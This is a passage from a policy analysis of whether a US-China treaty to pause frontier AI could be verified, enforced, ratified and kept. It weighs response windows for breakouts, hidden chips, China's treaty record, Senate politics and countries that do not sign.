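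It is also unclear why a Chinese breakout would be decisive. In the simulation where the United States waits three years, China gets ahead for a while, but the United States still finishes first. The payoff of 3.2 for a successful breakout therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because China could use it to cripple American networks. If only finishing first matters, China has much less reason to cheat, and the agreement is safer than the dates suggest.

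The paper's most serious problem is that its payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, while its simulations use 80%. At 80%, a race is so dangerous that the United States would rather tolerate a Chinese breakout than restart the race. Its threat to do so is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters China. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat credible, but by month 10.4 the agreement is too burdensome to maintain, so it could hold for only about four months.

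A lower risk of catastrophe would not make the agreement last. If a single country's full-speed takeoff carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the threat to restart would be credible from the first day, but avoiding a race would be worth less. The agreement would end almost immediately, or by month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much.

Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast, and a president shouldn't plan around it. The finding that the window shrinks is much better supported. In every variation Gan tries where the window starts above zero, it is shorter two years later. Lengthening the takeoff from 18 months to 36 hardly changes the date.

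### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A would hold AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040, about three times the 18.9 months. Its authors also supplied the model's lead, catch-up time and risks, some of which Lifland and colleagues offered "for the sake of example". Testing Plan A with these numbers can show whether its authors' beliefs are consistent with each other, but not whether they are right.

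Some features of Plan A would make the window shorter than in the basic model. By 2035, American and Chinese companies would have been sharing research for years, and their models would be about equally good. According to figures Forethought cites, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute by 2040 and China 20%, compared with 80% and 8% before the deal. The formula for equal countries is therefore a better guide than the one for a leader and a follower.

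On the other hand, compute would grow more slowly under Plan A than the 300% a year that Gan assumes. Forethought quotes Plan A's own projection that the world's stock would grow by 26% to 100% a year from 2034. If a decisive lead requires 12 months' progress, the formula for equal parties gives an agreement that lasts 22 months with growth of 100%, and 60 months, the length of the planned pause, with growth of 26%.

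These figures assume that a cheating country could use all its chips, including those in inspected data centres. Under Plan A, it would probably have to rely on hidden chips. In the model, research speed depends on the square root of compute, so a project with 1.5% of its country's chips would advance 12% as fast as the full programme. Even with compute growing at Gan's rapid rate, the agreement between equals would then last about 49 months instead of 12. If China hid 7.5% of its chips, the agreement would last about 35 months. With Plan A's slower growth, it would last longer than the five years in both cases. Better algorithms would shorten these times, and a small hidden project would also be harder to find.

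Plan A's prospects therefore depend far more on inspectors keeping the declared data centres under control than on their finding every chip. Forethought describes what could happen if they lost control. AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an explosion in AI progress about five times as fast. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much compute as in 2030, so an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks. By 2040 it would take less than a day. No government could detect a violation, agree on what it meant and restart its own research in that time.

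This is why Plan A threatens to destroy a cheater's data centres instead of just restarting the race. But a threat is credible only if the country making it would want to carry it out after the other side cheats. In Gan's game, a country that has been cheated is better off restarting the race than waiting. It might not be better off destroying data centres. If China destroyed American data centres, it would lose its own in return, along with the factories and robots that by then would make up most of its economy. Forethought doubts that leaders would carry out the threat, and suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would contradict the understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, that humans should always be involved in military decisions.

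A simpler solution would be to stop building data centres and chip factories during the pause. In the model, the response window then stays the same for as long as the pause lasts. Forethought leans towards starting this way, partly because governments could lift a ban on new hardware later but would hate to destroy existing hardware. But AI would then have to improve through better algorithms, which leak easily to secret projects and may produce systems whose reasoning people can't read. Americans would also give up much of the economic growth that makes Plan A attractive.

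A halt like the one in the MIRI draft faces the same difficulty for much longer. Scher and colleagues concede that advances in AI capabilities or methods could weaken their agreement. Growth in compute would weaken it too, so a halt lasting decades would probably need to limit the total number of chips as well as training runs.

### What an American negotiator could ask for

The length of a pause should depend on how quickly each side can detect and answer a violation, rather than on how far ahead the United States is when it signs. A treaty could require faster detection each year, or set a date for ending the pause before there is too little time to respond to a violation. It could also require evidence that monitoring had improved before each extension. A limit on new chips would achieve more than any of these measures, but would cost both economies more.

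The U.S. president would need the chips, staff and legal authority to restart halted AI work within days. Work on cheaper monitoring would have to begin well before the talks, because if monitoring costs too much, no level of inspection will both deter cheating and be worth paying for.

China would also have to worry about its own response window, and the United States has far more chips with which to break out. To keep China in a pause for more than a year or so, Washington would probably have to let Chinese inspectors detect American cheating as quickly as Americans could detect Chinese cheating.

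## Whether Beijing and Washington would sign and keep a treaty

Even a treaty that inspectors could check would work only if both governments were willing to sign and keep it. China has proposed far more international governance of AI than the United States has, but none of its proposals would limit what either country can build.

### What China has proposed

In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. Most of it is about spreading AI, such as by building data centres, sharing data and training people in poorer countries. On safety, it calls for risk assessments and common standards but includes no inspections or cap on AI training.

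Li also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A year later 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, founded it, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South".

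Dodge and Hochberg see these proposals as a way to slow the country that leads in AI. But WAICO can't delay American companies, because the United States hasn't joined and the organization has no power over them. So far, WAICO looks more like a Chinese bid for influence and customers in developing countries.

Chinese officials seem to worry about the technology itself. Besides the tests for extreme risks at Shanghai AI Lab, Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites guidance in which an important technical advisory committee publicly and realistically assessed the weaknesses of Chinese models. China has regulated generative AI since 2023 and recently extended its rules to human-like chatbots and to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. But the same article cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with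 biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Sheehan says China's early rules were mainly meant to protect its controls on information. Officials may therefore regulate chatbots carefully without having thought much about losing control of a superintelligence.

Beijing could be sincerely worried about AI and also want to slow the United States, just as American supporters of export controls worry about AI and want to slow China. A president therefore needs to judge whether China would accept limits on itself, not which motive is the real one.

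### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues found no clear sign that China is racing to build superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. American technology companies have also warned of a Chinese race, and they benefit if the government responds by regulating them less. Rendall and colleagues compare this to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

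A country that isn't racing to build superintelligence would give up little by promising not to build it, but might still refuse to sign. Friedman argues that Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI of their own to better AI developed under foreign inspection. The Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its security and uses AI to manage Chinese society, so on this view Beijing would object more to the inspections than to the ban on superintelligence.

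### How well China has kept its agreements

McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department during Trump's first term, says China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments. He gives no examples, but there are some. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and within a few years a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for uranium enrichment centrifuges. Beijing has never accepted a cap on its nuclear arsenal. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan, so it might also suspend AI inspections over an unrelated dispute.

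The closest precedent for an AI deal may be the promise Xi and President Obama made in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking. It did not provide for inspections or penalties. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions over the next year, although the decline had begun before the promise. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

In a January 2020 trade deal, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. Chad Bown, an economist then at the Peterson Institute, calculated that it bought none of the extra amount. The pandemic explains only part of the shortfall. China complied better with a World Trade Organization ruling against its export quotas on rare earths, metals used in electronics and magnets. It scrapped the quotas within months of the final ruling in 2014, though by then they had been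 in place for years.

Since 1997 China has also let international inspectors into its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. This shows that the Party can tolerate foreigners checking civilian industry, though the inspections have not covered anything China considered decisive for its future.

Beijing has tended to comply when the obligation was specific, outsiders could detect a violation and China gave up little by complying, as with ozone-destroying gases. A cap on AI training would be specific, and outsiders might be able to detect a large violation, but China would have to give up more. This record is a good reason not to rely on a promise without inspections, but it doesn't support Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China would certainly cheat.

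### Whether any terms would suit both governments

Friedman's main objection to Plan A is that facing the same danger doesn't make the two countries agree on how to divide the benefits of AI. The plan offers China access to research, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Those are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. If a treaty instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Inspections wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because they only show whether each side is keeping to the terms.

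Plan A argues that China would gain from an enforced tie because it is behind, and that Washington should accept one because a race could end with an AI that nobody controls. According to Friedman, Plan A also expects the Communist Party to take superintelligence more seriously once the stakes are obvious. He calls this an "awakening" theory of politics, which treats disagreement as the result of a lack of information.

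In a well-known 1995 paper on such bargains, James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI will undo nuclear deterrence, asked why countries fight when a settlement would spare both the losses of war. Each country compares the settlement with what it expects to get from fighting, so they can settle only if their minimum demands add up to no more than there is to divide.

The same reasoning works for an AI race. Suppose each government multiplies the share of world influence it expects by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Washington expects 80% of the influence if the race continues. Beijing is more hopeful about its own chances and expects 40%, so at least one of them is wrong. These shares are invented, but they show how much depends on the perceived danger:

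| Chance of avoiding catastrophe in a race | Chance of avoiding it under a treaty | Smallest share Washington would accept | Smallest share Beijing would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 72% | 28% | 14% |
| 70% | 90% | 62% | 31% |
| 95% | 99% | 77% | 38% |

The chances in the top row are Lifland's estimates for a race at nearly full speed and for Plan A. With those chances, both governments would accept an equal division of influence and many unequal ones. If the chance of surviving a race is 70%, the smallest shares they would accept add up to 93%, so a treaty is possible only if the United States keeps between 62% and 69% of the influence. If the chance is 95%, those shares add up to 115%, and no terms satisfy both.

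So Friedman is right if the governments think the danger is small, and Plan A is right if both think it is very large. The country that is ahead gives up a lot by accepting a tie. On these assumptions, even if a treaty removed the danger completely, a president would accept a tie only after concluding that a race carried at least a 37.5% chance of catastrophe. Trump does not talk as if he believes that. In September he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", and that "we're going to keep it that way", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

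The calculation leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn and assumes that the terms would last. Once Chinese companies had caught up, Beijing would be in a stronger position and could demand more. Washington can foresee this, so it has a reason not to let them catch up. Fearon considered this kind of problem one of the main causes of war, because a country that is growing stronger can't easily convince others that it won't use its future strength.

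Washington would reduce the problem by offering benefits it could take back. It could let Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres under inspection, or use the best American models without learning how to build them. If Beijing cheated, Washington could cut off access. Inspectors would have to stop companies from using rented chips to train forbidden models, since Washington couldn't take back a model once it was trained. China would get real economic benefits, and the United States would keep most of its advantage in chips and methods. Beijing might well find this humiliating, because its AI industry would depend on American permission.

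Brundage and Werner suggest another concession, in which Washington would reassure Beijing that it doesn't intend to use AI to undermine the Party's authority. The United States would give up almost nothing by doing this. The reassurance would address what Chinese leaders probably fear most, and might make them more willing to take precautions. But they would find it hard to believe, because the next American president might think differently.

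A workable treaty would probably keep the United States ahead, though by less than an unlimited race might, and set dates for reviewing its terms. It would be possible only if both governments considered the race quite dangerous, and neither has shown that it does.

### Whether the United States could keep its word

Beijing would have its own doubts about whether Washington would comply. Congress controls federal spending, companies own the data centres and can go to court, and states influence where anyone can build. Friedman complains that Plan A instead depicts an alarmed president who quickly reorganises private companies and commits the country for a decade.

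Since the 1960s, no party has held the 67 Senate seats needed to approve a treaty alone. Even after Democratic gains in November's elections, a treaty would need many Republican votes. In 1999 a treaty banning all nuclear tests got only 48 votes. In December 2010 the Senate approved New START, the nuclear treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26, after President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex to win over Republicans. Senators might similarly want money for chip factories, power plants or cyber defence before approving limits on AI.

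A president can make a deal with other countries without the Senate's consent, as Obama did with the Iran nuclear deal of 2015. Iran accepted intensive inspections and limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The State Department described the deal as political commitments, rather than a treaty or an executive agreement. During the talks, 47 Republican senators led by Tom Cotton wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen".

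Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with its limits. A year later Iran began to exceed them. In June 2025 American bombers struck nuclear sites that inspectors had monitored under the deal. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that an American promise might not outlast the president who made it, and that opening a site to inspectors does not protect it from attack. China has less reason to fear bombing because it can defend itself far better than Iran could, but it still has reason to doubt that an American promise would last.

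Senate approval helps a treaty last, though not as much as one might expect. New START, which had that approval, took effect in 2011 and survived Trump's first term. But it allowed only one extension, which Biden and Vladimir Putin used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation two years later. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the governments concluded no formal agreement, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An AI treaty with a fixed term would also have to be renewed or replaced, possibly at a time when American and Chinese leaders were barely speaking.

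A president can also leave a treaty without asking the Senate. George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice. In 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding presidents to withdraw from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could include a similar rule in the law implementing an AI treaty, but no court has decided whether such a rule is constitutional.

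China could sign more easily than the United States, because Xi doesn't need to win over an opposition. But for the same reason, nobody in China could stop him from abandoning the treaty. Neither government can reliably guarantee what its successors will do, so the terms would have to stay attractive to both. A notice period would at least give each side time to restart its AI programme, and a stronger American law would make a sudden American withdrawal less likely.

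### Who would support a treaty at home

The day before Trump and Xi met in September, 17 Democratic senators wrote to Trump asking him to negotiate a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use frontier AI. They wanted technology to verify it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that the letter, led by Chris Van Hollen, also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause. Even if all 17 voted for a treaty, it would still need 50 more votes in the Senate.

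The same month, 29 House Democrats wrote to the secretaries of state and the Treasury. *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), from the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, lists their aims, which include shared "red lines" for safety, a crisis channel and action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties. They did not ask for a cap on development. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, went a little further and called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

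A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closest to a mandate for a treaty. In May, before the Beijing summit, Sanders had urged Trump and Xi to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence (*Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls for the same purpose. People who broke its ban on superintelligence could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill defines superintelligence to include AI that only matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so it might forbid systems that companies expect to build soon.

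The bill would also ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI in the United States, whether or not China agreed to anything. Anyone who shares Vance's worry that China would keep developing AI would find the bill hard to support. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described support for the bill as unclear. Even the Alliance for Secure AI did not endorse the ban, though its chief executive wants an enforceable deal with China.

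Resistance comes from both parties. In November 2025 Tom Cotton, who wrote the letter to Iran, joined the Democrat Chris Coons to propose a resolution supporting "preserving American dominance in AI" and limits on chip sales to China (Roll Call, *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China*, 2025). Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in June that the United States could extend its lead by denying China chips (remarks republished by the Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

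A senator can support talks with China and still oppose the concessions that might make them succeed. In October 2025 a group of Senate Democrats told Trump that AI chips should never be part of a bargain with Beijing. One of them, Ben Ray Luján, later signed Van Hollen's letter asking for a formal agreement. His positions are consistent if China will accept an agreement for its own safety. If Beijing insists on getting chips in return, a president might have to choose between a treaty China will sign and one the Senate will approve.

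The views of American companies would matter a great deal to whether Washington signed. In 2022 the Senate approved international limits on a group of refrigerant gases by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour, largely because American manufacturers wanted them. Some AI companies have moved towards supporting limits on AI. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology chief executives urged the United Nations to act in September. Casar said that some people in the industry objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. They might accept a treaty that also stopped their Chinese competitors.

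Other companies would probably fight it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in August of the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues note. Chip makers would lose a lot under the MIRI draft, since nobody would need new chips for larger training runs. They might prefer Plan A, under which the world keeps building data centres.

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could hurt a treaty's chances even more. In 1999 the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories told senators they could not guarantee the arsenal's reliability without tests, which helped opponents defeat the test ban. If an intelligence chief said that China could hide a decisive AI project, or a general said that the armed forces needed better AI models, many senators would have a respectable reason to vote no. But these agencies would also gain from inspections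 in China, so a president might persuade them with intelligence funding and a strong plan for restarting American development.

Polls show that most Americans worry about AI, and some of that worry crosses party lines. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon have both opposed data centres. But voters who worry about AI won't necessarily support a particular treaty, and opponents would tell them that the treaty helped China. Trump might find ratification easier than a Democratic president would, because many Republicans would hesitate to oppose him and Democrats have already asked him to negotiate.

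### Countries that do not sign

A treaty between the United States and China would stop the two leaders but no one else. Scher and colleagues expect that if those two paused alone, someone else would catch up within a couple of years. A few more signatories would therefore be enough at first, but a long halt would need almost every country with advanced chips.

The most important other countries are Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, the Netherlands, home to the company that makes the machines used to print them, and South Korea, which makes most of their high-speed memory. With those three on their side, Washington and Beijing could keep chips from a country that refused to join. But Friedman points out that such governments have their own interests and would want something in return, such as exemptions, security guarantees or access to technology. He thinks Plan A assumes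 these conflicts won't arise when it calls worldwide participation "surprisingly easy".

Taiwan is an especially difficult case because Beijing would not sign a treaty that treated the island as a country. Diplomats have worked around this before. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and international nuclear inspectors work there under an arrangement that involves the United States. Chip auditors could work under a similar arrangement. Taiwan would have good reason to object to any auditors from China, but Beijing might not trust the results without them.

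American companies could also move work abroad. They are building large data centres in the United Arab Emirates, for example. A treaty would have to cover chips and research controlled by American and Chinese companies anywhere in the world. Otherwise, a company could train its next model in a country that had not signed.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how two rivals can start a treaty that others later join. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts. Countries without nuclear weapons then bargained for access to civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Most countries eventually joined, but China and France did not do so until 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. An AI treaty would need its important members sooner than that.

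Open-weight models make the problem harder. The parties could stop publishing new ones, but they couldn't recall Kimi K3.1 Pro or anything else people have already downloaded. A company in a country outside the treaty could improve such a model with much less compute than it would need to build one from scratch. But it would no longer have newer American or Chinese models to copy, so its progress would probably slow. Each powerful open-weight model released before a treaty gives countries outside it a better starting point, so Washington and Beijing have a reason to restrict such models early, even if they can't yet agree on anything else.

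### What would show that they were serious

Each government's choice of delegates will help show what it wants from the talks. In 2024 Beijing sent diplomats who wanted to discuss export controls. Sending scientists who test models would suggest it now wanted to discuss the risks of AI. Washington has so far relied heavily on Treasury officials. It could add people who have negotiated inspections, and senators from both parties. Senators observed the nuclear talks with the Soviet Union from 1985, and understood the resulting treaties better when they voted on them.

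Reuters reported that after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions made by AI. China could also publish that understanding in its own words. McGuire had expected nuclear weapons to be the only case in which both countries would give up the military advantages of AI. A Chinese text would be evidence that he was too pessimistic, although a promise about human involvement would be very hard to verify.

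A stronger sign would be an honest list of China's AI chips, which American agencies could compare with their own estimates. The list would have to include smuggled chips. Disclosing those would embarrass Beijing and help Washington close the smuggling routes, so a government that only wanted to slow the Americans down would be unlikely to do it. In exchange, the United States could offer its own list, including chips that American companies keep abroad.

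The most convincing step Washington could take would be to pass a law that let the government stop a private training run. Without one, an American president can't promise that American companies will obey a limit. Funding verification equipment would also be a good sign, as would inviting Chinese experts to try out inspections at an American data centre. A president could then ask for the same access in China, and would learn something from a refusal.

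Friedman would build an agreement gradually, with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. The incident channel announced in September offers an early test, because each government will eventually have an AI accident that the other hasn't noticed and will have to decide whether to report it.
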